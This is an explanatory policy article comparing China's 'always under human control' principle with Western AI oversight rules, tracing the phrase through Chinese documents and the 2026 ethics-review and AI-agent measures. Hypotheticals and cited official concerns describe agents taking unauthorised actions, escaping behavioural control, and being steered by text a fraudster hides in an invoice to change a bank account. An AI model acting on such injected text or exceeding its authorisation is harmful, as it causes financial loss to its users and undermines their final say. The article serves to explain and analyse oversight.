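# Human control of AI in Chinese regulation, compared with Western oversight requirements

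## What do "human control" and "human oversight" of AI mean?

Human control of artificial intelligence (AI) is a principle of Chinese policy under which people keep the final decision over an AI system and can intervene in it or stop it. The phrase appears in ethics norms, technical frameworks, rules for AI products and Xi Jinping's speeches. Lawmakers in Europe and other Western countries use the term human oversight for a legal requirement that people monitor an AI system and can correct, override or stop it. The two terms mean nearly the same thing. They differ more in the kind of text they appear in, and therefore in whether anyone is required to act on them.

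Suppose a company hands its invoices to an AI agent, a system that uses tools to plan and carry out tasks rather than only answering questions. A bill for 40,000 yuan arrives from a regular supplier. The agent matches it to an order, accepts a new bank account number and prepares the transfer. Who may approve the payment? Who can stop it, and until when? If the new account belongs to a fraudster, is the clerk on duty, the company, the firm that built the agent, or the bank responsible for the loss?

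*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) separates prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. When an agent handles an invoice, it predicts that the invoice is genuine, recommends paying it, decides to make the transfer and sends the money. A person can intervene between any two of those steps, or not at all. The book also separates access control, such as permission to read the ledger, from action control, such as permission to move money out of the account. A company that has thought hard about who sees its data may not have considered what the agent may do with it.

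Being liable for a loss is separate from approving or stopping an action. A clerk can approve a payment without owing any of the money, and a company can owe the full amount of an invoice that nobody there saw. The law may also leave liability unclear. *China's regulation of artificial intelligence* (Ding, 2025) describes this problem for self-driving cars. China's traffic statutes assume a human driver and do not settle who the driver is once the car largely drives itself, so a crash victim cannot be sure whom to sue.

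### Approving, monitoring and setting limits

The strictest arrangement, which engineers call a human in the loop, requires a person to approve every decision. If an AI system processes a company's invoices, for example, a clerk must approve each payment. This gives the clerk complete control over a single invoice, but checking 1,000 invoices a day at one minute each takes almost 17 hours, so the company either hires more clerks or shortens each check to a few seconds. People also tend to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong, which is called automation bias. A clerk who has approved two hundred correct payments in a row may well approve the next one without opening the invoice.

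Under monitoring, also called "human on the loop", an AI agent makes payments by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The person has to notice a fault in time, because stopping the agent doesn't reverse payments it has already sent, and some transfers are hard to recall.

A manager can also set the goals and limits in advance without reviewing individual payments. For example, if the agent can pay at most 5,000 yuan per bill, it can't make the 40,000-yuan transfer. But these limits only prevent problems the manager foresaw. A fraudster could still get the full amount by splitting it into eight bills of 5,000 yuan.

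Most companies would mix the three forms of control. The rules are hard to interpret because all three can count as "human control", although they put different people in charge (a clerk, a supervisor, or a manager who may since have left the firm) and fail in different ways. Western oversight rules have some of the same ambiguity, but Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the EU's main provision on human oversight, at least applies to defined systems and to firms with legal duties.

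### Three uses of *kekong*

Chinese documents often describe technology as *kekong* (可控), "controllable", meaning that it can stay within set limits. The documents do not always specify who sets the limits or who controls the technology, and the word has at least three uses.

In one sense, *kekong* ("controllable") describes a system that behaves predictably. The law firm HSF Kramer summarises China's 2022 rules on deep synthesis, meaning deepfakes and other synthetic media, as requiring service providers to have "secure and controllable technical safeguards". Here the safeguards must be controllable, and no human decision is involved. An invoice agent would be *kekong* in this sense if it reliably kept to its limits, even when no one was in the office.

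"Controllability" can also mean that people can stop the system. The 2021 ethical norms, which appear in full in the Ministry of Science and Technology's *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021), list "ensure controllability and trustworthiness" (确保可控可信) as one of six basic requirements. This requirement includes a right to suspend an AI system at any time. This use of the word is the closest to Western oversight.

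Another term, *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), or indigenous controllability, means freedom from dependence on foreign technology. Xi used it at a Politburo study session in April 2025, where he called for AI hardware and software of this kind along with breakthroughs in high-end chips and basic software, according to Xinhua's *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十次集体学习时强调 坚持自立自强 突出应用导向 推动人工智能健康有序发展* (2025). An invoice agent running on Chinese chips and a Chinese model could meet that test even if nobody at the company knew how to switch it off, while one built on an American model would fail it even if it were easy to stop.

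English translations tend to use "controllable" for all of these meanings. When *zizhu* comes before the word, the subject is nearly always supply chains. When the word appears in a list, such as "safe, reliable, controllable, and fair" in HSF Kramer's account of the Shanghai Declaration that China issued in 2024, it could mean predictable or stoppable. The drafters probably did not need to choose between the two.

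Phrases about people are similarly loose. In July 2026 Jiang Yi, spokesman of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning agency, told reporters that the development of AI must be led by people (由人主导), as reported in IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). He was speaking of AI's development as a whole, alongside risk warnings and the effects on employment, which suggests government direction of the industry more than an individual employee's control over a particular system.

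### Which Chinese documents bind

Companies must follow wording about human control only if it appears in a legally binding document. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, writes most of China's AI rules, some jointly with other bodies such as the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). TC260 is the cybersecurity standards committee.

| Document | Issued by | Example | Does it bind companies? |
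|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Personal Information Protection Law | Yes, where an article sets a duty |
| Administrative regulation | State Council, the cabinet | Regulation on Network Data Security Management | Yes |
| Departmental measures or provisions | CAC, MIIT and other departments | Interim measures on generative AI, 2023 | Yes |
| Policy opinions | State Council or departments | "AI+" opinions, 2025 | Generally no; they direct officials |
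| Mandatory standard (GB) | Standardisation Administration | GB 45438-2025, on labelling AI content | Yes |
| Recommended standard (GB/T) | Standardisation Administration | GB/T 45654-2025, on the security of generative AI services | Not by itself |
| Framework | TC260 | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, 2025 | No |
| Ethical norms | National expert committee | Norms of 2021 | No |

The titles are a poor guide, and even specialists misclassify the documents. HSF Kramer's overview lists the deep synthesis provisions among TC260's technical standards, but they are binding rules from the CAC.

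No law obliges a company to follow a recommended standard, but regulators and industry widely refer to such standards when they judge whether a company has complied with the law, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a lawyers' guide. A firm that ignores one may have to explain why. TC260's framework has a less direct effect, by influencing later measures and standards. Non-binding documents can also develop into binding rules. Legal 500 attributes the 2026 measures on ethics review, in which a committee examines an AI project before it may go ahead, to concern that earlier ethics guidelines had no means of enforcement.

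Enforcement is another test of which requirements bind in practice. In April 2026 the CAC began a nationwide campaign against unlawful AI applications. Legal 500 lists its targets as missing filings, weak security review, poor governance of training data, missing labels, and false or harmful content. The list does not include the absence of a person able to stop the system. This is thin evidence, since one campaign may have had other priorities, but it suggests that companies faced a greater risk of enforcement that spring for missing labels than for lacking such a person.

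### Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law

A provision in a high-ranking law does not necessarily impose a duty. The best example is Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law, which the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress added on 28 October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) presented it as the law's first article specifically on AI.

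In the English version in HKU's *China AI Governance Triangle* (2025), the article provides that the state will support basic research and key technologies such as algorithms, and promote training data resources and computing power. China Daily's *AI support at heart of cybersecurity revision* (2025) lists the remaining aims as better ethics rules, stronger risk monitoring, assessment and "safety oversight", and wider application of AI. This oversight is government supervision of the industry, not a person watching a particular system, and the provision does not mention human control.

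So Article 20 gives the company with the invoice agent nothing to comply with. Legal 500 also finds no detailed obligations in it, and says it matters because it gives later AI rules a basis in statute. The same amendment sharply raised penalties for network security failures, with fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for operators of critical information infrastructure, but these penalties don't cover failing to keep a human in charge of an AI system.

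Other statutes are more demanding. The Personal Information Protection Law, for example, imposes substantive duties on companies that process personal data. But no Chinese statute yet covers AI as a whole.

### Where the Chinese AI law stands

As of December 2026 China has no comprehensive AI law, and the government has published no official draft. The justice minister said in March that work on AI legislation would speed up this year. In May the State Council put comprehensive AI legislation on its agenda for the year, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an NDRC official, promised faster work on a "foundational, comprehensive" law, along with separate legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported her remarks and noted that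 China still had no national statute devoted to AI.

The NPCSC's *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026), its legislative plan as revised in April, lists 15 bills for continued debate and 19 for a first reading, none of them on AI. AI is instead among the preparatory projects, on which the bodies concerned should press ahead with research and drafting while the Standing Committee decides later whether to take them up. The plan lists it as "healthy development of AI", next to projects on taxation, farming and online abuse, and does not commit the Committee to a single "AI Law". Chinese bills normally go through up to three readings, so a statute in 2027 is possible, but the legislature would have to move faster.

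Scholars have drafted AI laws of their own to fill the gap, but these have no legal force. Legal 500 describes one draft, led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, that would create a dedicated AI regulator and require licences for high-risk activities, and another, from the China University of Political Science and Law, that would govern advanced systems more strictly and set fuller rules on liability. These scholarly drafts are sometimes quoted abroad as "China's draft AI law".

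### European and American instruments

The EU has fewer ranks of regulatory documents than China, and they are easier to tell apart. An EU regulation such as the AI Act is law in every member state without national parliaments having to pass it. A harmonised standard translates the regulation's general requirements into technical detail. European standards bodies write it at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and following it is voluntary. But once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A guideline explains how the Commission interprets the law. It does not bind companies or courts, and the Court of Justice of the EU has the final say on interpretation. Harmonised standards resemble Chinese GB/T standards in that both are voluntary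 but risky to disregard. The benefit of following a harmonised standard is set out in the regulation itself, while the weight of a GB/T standard depends largely on how regulators choose to use it.

The United States has no general federal AI statute. In their commentary *2026全球AI立法大变局*, the Chinese legal scholars Liu and Li (2026) report that the White House published a framework for one in March 2026, that members of Congress introduced several AI bills in July, and that more than twenty states have their own AI laws. An American company with an invoice agent would have to look to those state laws, existing banking and payment rules, and its contracts with the bank and the firm that built the agent.

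## How did "always under human control" become a Chinese policy principle?

The expert committee that drew up China's AI governance principles in 2019 first used the phrase 始终处于人类控制之下, "always under human control", in the Ethical Norms of September 2021. Neither the 2019 principles nor the State Council's national AI plan of July 2017 had mentioned human control of AI. Chinese diplomats adopted the phrase in 2023. The global action plan of 2025 omitted it, and Xi Jinping brought it back in July 2026, in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai.

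| Document | Key phrase | In English | Addressed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Generation AI Development Plan, July 2017 | 确保人工智能安全、可靠、可控发展 | "ensure the safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI" | Government departments |
| Governance Principles, June 2019 | 安全可控 | "Safety and Controllability" | Everyone involved in developing AI |
| Ethical Norms, September 2021 | 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下 | "Ensure that AI is always under human control" | Anyone who manages, develops, supplies or uses AI |
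| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下 | "ensure that AI always remains under human control" | Developers |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | 安全可控 | "ensuring safety and controllability" | "All parties" worldwide |
| Xi's speech, 17 July 2026 | 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下 | "ensure that AI is always under human control" | All countries |

### From controllable development to controllable systems

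The 2017 plan is mostly about closing the gap with developed countries. The State Council's main warning about risk is a single paragraph that covers jobs, law, privacy and international relations and ends with a call for "controllable development", in the wording of DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The phrase refers to control over the development of a technology, which officials can exercise through budgets, permits and research priorities without dealing with any AI system directly. Later in the plan, the State Council tells regulators to keep AI's development "secure and controllable" by watching its effect on employment in the near term and on social ethics in the long term, which is also a task for a ministry.

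The Chinese text mentions a "human in the loop" (人在回路) only in lists of research projects, where the person's role is to make the combined system more capable. The drafters also listed "robot alienation" (机器人异化) among the problems that countries should study together, but did not explain the term.

To carry out the plan, an office in the science ministry set up the National New Generation AI Governance Specialist Committee, which published eight principles on 17 June 2019. Zhang (2019), in *New principles in place for future AI growth*, presented them as a framework for scientists and lawmakers. The fifth principle is "Safety and Controllability" in the English version from the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2019). Under this principle, AI systems should keep becoming more transparent, interpretable, reliable and controllable. This is closer to engineering than the 2017 wording because it applies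 to systems, which engineers can test. But the committee treated controllability as one quality among several and didn't say who should have control. The principle's closing words, on building the capacity to assess and control AI safety, repeat a target that the State Council had set for 2025.

The eighth principle mattered more for the later wording. In it, the committee called for research into the risks of more advanced future AI, so as to 确保人工智能始终朝着有利于人类的方向发展, or "ensure that AI always develops in a direction that benefits humanity". Two years later, the same committee kept the words "ensure that AI always" but replaced the part about benefiting humanity with a requirement for human control. A medical system that saved many lives but that no hospital could switch off would meet the 2019 wording but not the 2021 wording.

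### Article 3 of the Ethical Norms

The committee wrote the 2021 norms to elaborate on its 2019 principles. Article 3(IV) lists four entitlements, followed by the sentence on human control. The standard English version is *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

The article begins with 充分自主决策权 ("fully autonomous decision-making rights") for humans. It does not specify how often a person must decide, so a clerk who approves every invoice is exercising this right, but arguably so is a manager who set the AI agent's payment limit last year.

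Humans may also accept or reject a service that AI provides, and may withdraw from an interaction with AI at any time. These rights suit an individual customer, who can end a conversation with a bank's chatbot while it continues to serve everyone else. The committee did not promise that an employee would then take over. It mentioned alternatives only in Article 3(II), for vulnerable and special groups, "as necessary". The rights do little for a supplier whose invoice the agent reads, since the supplier may never learn that it is dealing with AI.

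The right to stop a system is much stronger, and it can't belong to every customer, because any one of them could then shut down a bank's chatbot for everyone. Translations differ on how strong it is. CSET uses "terminate", while AGORA's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a version in an American archive of AI policy documents, uses "suspend". The science ministry's Chinese text uses 中止 (*zhongzhi*), which normally means to break something off partway and leaves room to resume. Its homophone 终止 means to end something for good. "Suspend" is therefore the better translation, and the right is closer to pausing a system than to ending it permanently.

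AGORA's version also ends with AI under "meaningful human control", but the word "meaningful" is not in the Chinese. The addition matters because "meaningful human control" is an established term in the international debate on autonomous weapons, so a reader could easily conclude that the Chinese committee had adopted that term.

The article on control gives these rights to 人类, humankind. The committee could have written 用户, "users", as it did in Article 16, where it asks suppliers to give users a simple way to choose or leave an AI mode. Under Article 19, people who use AI should respect other people's right not to use it. Article 17 comes closest to an instruction for stopping a system. It says suppliers should be ready at any time to help "relevant entities" intervene in a system in accordance with the law. These entities could be a customer, a business or the police. The article on control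 therefore puts people before machines but does not specify which people hold the rights.

Article 3(V) similarly names humans as "the ultimately responsible entities" (最终责任主体) and states that everyone's responsibilities should be clear and nobody should evade an investigation. This is meant to stop people from blaming the machine as a defence. The issue has become less theoretical since 2021. At the 2026 World AI Conference, speakers debated whether AI agents should have their own legal status and liability, as Samm Sacks of the think tank New America reports in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the event. Under Article 3(V), ultimate responsibility would have to rest with a person or an organisation of people. But if an agent pays a fraudster, the article does not help a court choose between the clerk, the company and the developer.

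CSET points out in its introduction that the norms do not specify how they will be enforced and mention no punishment for violations. Under the closing articles, the committee interprets the norms and guides their implementation, while government departments, companies, universities and others "may" write more specific norms and measures based on them. The norms' status is obscure enough that AGORA, in a copy from 2024, still listed them as proposed and not yet enacted, although Article 25 put them into effect on the day of publication.

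### From domestic ethics to foreign policy

In 2021 the phrase was tied to domestic politics. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI gets ethical guidelines for the first time* linked the norms to Beijing's campaign to rein in large technology companies, and the norms do forbid data and platform monopolies, as well as setting out the rights described above.

Two years later Xi proposed the Global AI Governance Initiative, a list of suggestions for all governments. The official English text, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), states that "R&D entities" should make AI more explainable and predictable, improve their data, and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The Chinese phrase is identical to the one used in 2021, but nearly all the text around it has changed. The 2023 text omits the earlier rights to refuse a service, to withdraw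 and to stop a system. It makes developers responsible for ensuring control without giving anyone in particular the right to exercise it.

The rest of the sentence repeats four terms from the 2019 principles in the same order: AI should be 可审核、可监督、可追溯、可信赖 (open to audit and supervision, traceable and trustworthy). The drafters apparently took the engineering language of 2019 and inserted the human-control phrase from 2021. The result reads like a product specification. That isn't necessarily a retreat, since a right to stop a system is little use if no developer has built a way to stop it. But the Initiative doesn't mention the entitlements for people outside the industry that once came with the phrase.

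The phrase then disappeared for a while. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, which the World AI Conference published on 26 July 2025, sets out six principles and 13 areas of action, but neither it nor the Chinese version contains "human control". The plan returns to the 2019 wording, 安全可控. Its item on safety covers risk assessment, testing, tiered management, emergency response and traceability, but not a person's ability to intervene in a system or halt it.

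No official explained why the plan omitted the phrase. The most likely reason is that the plan was mainly about development. According to a commentary in China Daily (2025), China initiated it jointly with "global partners", and its central principle was aligning AI with development goals. Most of the text concerns infrastructure, data, energy and help for poorer countries, and governments that want more AI may not need a sentence on keeping it under control. The phrase was not yet obligatory in 2025, even in a major Chinese statement on AI governance.

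### Xi's speech of July 2026

In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) made four "observations" to the conference, the second of which is about risk. In its heading, he asks countries to ensure that AI is "secure and controllable" (安全可控), and he uses the phrase on human control a few lines later, so the 2019 and 2021 wordings appear together.

Xi listed the means of control, which earlier versions of the phrase had not done. He said countries should have laws and regulations, technical monitoring, early warning of risks, and emergency response (法律法规、技术监测、风险预警、应急响应) to prevent abuse and malicious use and keep AI under human control. The official English translation uses "put in place", but the Chinese verb, 推动构建, is closer to "promote the building of", a slightly weaker commitment. Governments organise all four measures, so control in the speech looks more like the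 management of floods or epidemics than like control in the 2021 norms, which meant that a person could say no to a machine or stop it. A country could adopt all four without giving individual users a way to refuse an AI service.

Xi had already used this list at the Politburo study session of April 2025, according to *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study*, an account of the meeting in the newsletter Geopolitechs. The aim there was AI that is safe, reliable and controllable. In Shanghai he linked the same list to human control.

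Xi ended the passage by saying that countries should jointly oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI" (泛化国家安全概念) and placing one country's security above that of others. He named no country, but the 2023 Initiative had already objected to "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain, and American limits on chip exports are the obvious target. That objection and the phrase on human control were in separate items in 2023 but in the same paragraph in 2026. There is a slight tension between them, because Xi was asking governments to treat AI as dangerous enough to need monitoring and emergency plans, but also to stop citing its dangers as a reason to keep it from one another.

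Near the end of the speech, Xi called for constant work on measures against loss of control (失控), when people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in the DigiChina forum that this was his first known use of the term for AI specifically; in January 2026 he had applied it to future technologies in general. Xi also spoke of "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险), and "inherent" could refer to flaws in the models' design. But Arcesati sees no clear sign that China's leaders share many AI safety researchers' worry that a system might pursue goals of its own. An essay published the day before the speech in the Party's main theory journal leaned towards a broader idea of human control that includes preserving human judgement and power.

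### A slogan, or a signal to ministries?

Chinese officials have used the phrase in ways that invite a cynical reading. In the Shanghai speech, Xi used "human control" only in the part addressed to all countries. When he turned to China's own regulation, he said that the country was improving its laws and ethical principles to make AI "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控), the 2017 formula. *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), a short report by the state news agency Xinhua, puts human control and the complaint about national security into one sentence and omits the laws, monitoring, warning systems and emergency response.

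China also reuses the text. In November 2025 a United Nations panel on science and technology asked for contributions on "the age of AI", and UNCTAD's *Contribution by China* (2025) consists of the 2023 Initiative. Such statements still serve a purpose abroad. Zheng (2026), in *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence*, interpreted the Shanghai speech as a bid for a leading role in setting global AI standards. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argues in the DigiChina forum that, now that Chinese models are approaching the frontier, Beijing gains credibility by sharing international concerns about safety. She leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic, and whether action will follow.

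The 2025 action plan, however, is hard to reconcile with the view that human control is chiefly a message for foreign audiences. It was the most diplomatic text of the series, and China's representative at the UN sent it to the Secretary-General within days (United Nations, *Carta de fecha 30 de julio de 2025 dirigida al Secretario General*, 2025), so it was the place to use such a message.

The other reading is that leaders announce a direction and ministries work out the rules. Chinese policy often works this way, and the Politburo's study sessions are one of the channels. CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2025) notes that these sessions can show which issues the leadership considers important. The April 2025 session was the first on AI since 2018, according to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025),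 and Xi used it to call for faster work on AI laws and ethical guidelines. A year later, the industry ministry and nine other departments issued the trial measures on ethics review. An industry expert quoted in Yao's *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (2026) called them an "extension, refinement and improvement" of the existing ethics system. The closing articles of the 2021 norms had invited departments to write roughly this kind of extension.

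The ethics measures are weaker evidence of the human-control principle than they seem, because reviewers also check for other things. CSET's introduction to the draft *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* describes committees that confirm that a technology neither endangers lives nor undermines the social order led by the Communist Party. A project could meet both criteria and still be hard to stop.

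In May 2026, the CAC and other departments issued guidelines under which users should have the final say over decisions an AI agent makes on its own, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The same report traces official concern about loss of control to a safety framework that appeared in 2024 under the CAC's guidance. Regulators were therefore working on the problem before Xi raised it publicly, and his Shanghai speech can't have caused the agent guidelines, which came out two months earlier. More plausibly, expert committees and regulators developed the idea and Xi then gave it his authority, which makes it harder for a ministry to drop.

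Xi's tone had already been changing. On 8 July, nine days before the conference, he told the country's scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026), by the Chinese policy consultancy Trivium China, described a shift from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". Kendra Schaefer, who directs technology research at Trivium, expects tighter regulation as a result, most likely more testing of models before release and stricter limits on what Chinese companies may publish.

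On balance, the evidence suggests that "always under human control" is more a policy signal than a slogan, though a loose one. Ministries have adopted parts of the idea in their rules rather than simply copying the phrase. The agent guidelines also make a badly needed change by giving the final decision to users, whereas the 2021 norms gave it to humankind.

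## What must developers in China do to keep AI systems and agents controllable?

Before a developer in China starts an AI project that could raise ethical risks, a committee must review it. The committee checks, among other things, whether users will be able to intervene in the system. This duty dates from spring 2026 and binds companies. A few weeks later, three departments went further in policy opinions on AI agents, stating that the user should have the final decision over what an agent does. But the opinions mostly set tasks for the departments themselves.

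Official news reports in English call both documents guidelines, which obscures the difference between them. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) called the binding measures a "trial guideline", and five weeks later its *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) called the opinions "implementation guidelines".

### How the ethics review works

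The industry ministry, MIIT, and nine other departments wrote the ethics review measures, which have 37 articles in the unofficial translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. Sources differ on their date. *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, a client alert from the law firm Latham & Watkins, gives 20 March 2026. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, a newsletter from the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI, gives 2 April, and the ministry announced the measures on 3 April. The departments probably signed them in March and published them in April. Under Article 37, the measures took effect on the day of issue, without a transition period. If that day was 20 March, they applied to developers for two weeks before publication.

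The measures cover research, development and "other activities" in China that may create risks for human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. That is broad enough to cover most consumer products. The firm that builds the invoice agent would apply for review. The company that uses it to pay bills probably would not have to, although "other activities" could arguably include such use.

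The project lead applies to their organisation's ethics committee. The application must explain how the algorithm works, where the data come from, how the developer will test the system and who it is for. It must also include a risk assessment with monitoring and emergency plans, and a written promise to follow the ethics rules. The committee must include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law, and the organisation must let it work independently. The draft required organisations to set up a committee only "where conditions permit", but Concordia AI notes that the final version dropped those words. An organisation that has no committee, or whose committee can't review the project adequately, sends it to an outside service centre.

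The committee then chooses a procedure according to the risk and the urgency.

| Procedure | When it applies | Who reviews | Time for a decision | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified | Everyday levels of risk, small changes to an approved plan, routine follow-ups | At least two committee members | 30 days | As the committee sets |
| General | Other projects | At least five members | 30 days, longer in complex cases | Generally at least every 12 months |
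| General plus expert re-examination | Projects on a government list | The committee, then a panel of experts that the authorities convene | 30 days, then 30 more | Generally at least every 6 months |
| Emergency | Public emergencies | The committee, under its own emergency rules | 72 hours, or 36 hours for its part if experts must follow | Strengthened |

The committee can approve a project, approve it after changes or reject it with reasons. An applicant who disagrees has three working days to appeal, and the appeal goes back to the same committee. After approval, the project leader must report any change in the risks, and the committee may suspend or terminate the project. This is the strongest stopping power in the measures, and it belongs to a committee inside the developer's own organisation rather than to the product's users.

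The weakness of that arrangement is that a committee of a company's employees and invited experts may have to delay a product the company badly wants to release. The authorities have some oversight, because organisations must register their committees on a national platform and submit annual reports. A service centre is somewhat more independent of the developer, but the developer is still its client. Concordia AI reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, is looking into opening such a centre and also plans to write standards for the reviews. The final measures at least forbid a centre from carrying out both the first review and the expert re-examination of the same project.

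### The controllability test in Article 15(3)

Controllability is a fairly new subject for Chinese ethics reviews. In September 2023, the Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies issued general review rules for all of science, with five principles: human well-being, respect for life, fairness, reasonable control of risk, and openness. The 2026 AI measures repeat these and add privacy and "controllable and trustworthy" AI. The 2021 ethical norms already included the latter principle, which is now part of a compulsory procedure.

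Article 15 sets out six subjects for the committee to examine, of which controllability and trustworthiness is the third. It contains three separate checks.

The committee considers whether the system is robust enough for "open environments, extreme situations, and interfering factors". For the invoice agent, an open environment might mean a supplier who changes the layout of its bills. An extreme situation might be 2,000 invoices on the last day of the year, and an interfering factor could be text that a fraudster has hidden in an invoice to make the agent change an account number. This is *kekong* in the sense of predictable behaviour. (Chinese frameworks for the most advanced AI add circuit breakers for extreme situations, which the review measures don't mention.)

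It also considers whether users can "control, guide, and intervene in the basic operation" of the system, which is the closest the measures come to human oversight in the Western sense. "Basic operation" suggests that users don't need a say in every decision. If a clerk can pause an invoice agent, lower its payment limit and correct its entries, the developer has a good case that the agent passes, even if it makes hundreds of payments without individual approval. The measures omit the 2021 right to suspend a system at any time, although a committee could still interpret "intervene" to include it. They also don't specify who counts as a user. For the invoice agent, it may be the clerk or her employer, but not the supplier waiting for the money.

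Finally, the developer must have plans for continuous monitoring and for emergencies. The committee checks that these plans exist but doesn't have to verify that they work.

None of the three checks sets a minimum standard. Article 15 lists what the committee should focus on but doesn't require it to reject a system that users can't interrupt, so a committee could decide that the system's other merits make up for this fault. CAICT and another institute, the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), plan supporting standards that should make reviews more uniform. According to Concordia AI, these will cover risk assessment, committees, service centres, procedures and reviewers' skills. The list doesn't include a technical standard for what counts as being able to intervene, which would be more useful to an engineer.

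Geopolitechs argues that the measures resemble the EU AI Act and the OECD's principles but put more weight on controllability in practice. That may prove true of the reviews, but it is hard to see in the text, where controllability is one of six subjects. The newsletter also says the system requires ride-hailing and food-delivery platforms to build human override functions into their algorithms, but the 37 articles contain no such duty. The closest provision is a check, under fairness, for measures against "algorithmic exploitation".

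### Projects that need a second review

Three kinds of project have to go to outside experts after the committee has approved them:

- systems that integrate people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions, life or health;
- models, applications and systems that can influence public opinion, mobilise society or shape social consciousness;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve safety or health risks.

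The third item deals most directly with human control. A system that adjusts drug doses in a hospital without asking a doctor would need a second review, and one that runs a chemical plant probably would too. The invoice agent would not, however autonomous it is, because even losing all of a company's money is not a risk to safety or health. The drafters did not define "highly autonomous", so a hospital system that proposes doses for a nurse to confirm might fall outside the list, even if the nurse confirms every dose without looking.

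The second item covers a different kind of control. Even a recommendation algorithm that does exactly what its users tell it to can need the extra review, because the authorities are concerned about its effect on the public.

Developers submit the project to the local authorities, or to the relevant central department if they are centrally owned enterprises or institutions. An expert panel then examines whether the committee's opinion was compliant and reasonable. The committee makes the final decision based on the experts' opinion.

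Article 26 exempts some projects from this second stage. If a system already needs registration, filing or approval under rules such as those on deep synthesis, recommendation algorithms or generative AI, and those rules include ethical requirements, expert re-examination "may no longer be required". The exemption doesn't affect the committee's own review, but it could exclude a large part of the second item, since many of the systems that reach a mass audience fall under one of those rules. It is doubtful that officials handling filings look as closely at users' ability to intervene, since this was not among the targets of the CAC's April campaign. The exemption probably matters less for the third item, because a control system inside a factory or hospital is less likely to need a filing as a public internet service.

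### Three kinds of decision by an AI agent

On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the planning agency NDRC and MIIT jointly issued the Implementation Opinions on agents. The translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* has 38 points, ten of them on safety and governance. The rest cover technology, markets and uses, from diagnosing crop pests to drafting court documents. The Opinions are part of the State Council's programme to raise adoption of agents and similar products above 70% by 2027. In the Chinese text printed by the newsletter Sinocism, the opening principles contain the old formula 安全可控, "safe and controllable", but the slogan about human control doesn't appear.

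The safety points respond to privacy leaks, unauthorised actions (越权操作) and loss of control over behaviour (行为失控). An official named these problems in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) and blamed them on agents' high autonomy and extensive permissions.

Point 6 matters most for human control. It distinguishes decisions that only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions the agent may make by itself. Users should keep the right to know about the agent's autonomous actions and "the ultimate decision-making authority" over them. The agent should stay within its authorisation.

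The departments gave no examples, so developers have to do the sorting. Suppose an office agent handles a small company's mail, its offers to customers and its bills. A cautious developer might divide the work like this:

| Task | Who decides | What the user does | Can the user undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting mail | The agent | Checks the folders now and then | Usually, unless the agent deletes something |
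| Sending a customer an offer | The agent, with authorisation | Sets a price range or approves the draft | Not easily once the customer accepts |
| Paying a regular supplier up to 5,000 yuan | The agent, with authorisation | Sets the limit and the list of accounts | Only if the money can be recalled |
| Paying 40,000 yuan into a new account | The user | Telephones the supplier, then approves or refuses | Only if the money can be recalled |

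Even the task in the first row, which looks harmless, can go wrong. If the agent files a supplier's final payment reminder as advertising, the user doesn't find out about the debt until the payment deadline has passed. The agent has determined what its user gets to know without exceeding its authority.

In the case of the offer, the effect of requiring "authorisation" depends on how often the developer asks for it. If the developer asks before every offer, the user reads each one and the agent saves little more than typing. If the developer asks once, on a permissions screen during installation, the agent can offer every customer the maximum discount for a year without breaking any rule. Point 6 is compatible with both designs, but under the second there is little practical difference between a decision that needs authorisation and one the agent makes alone.

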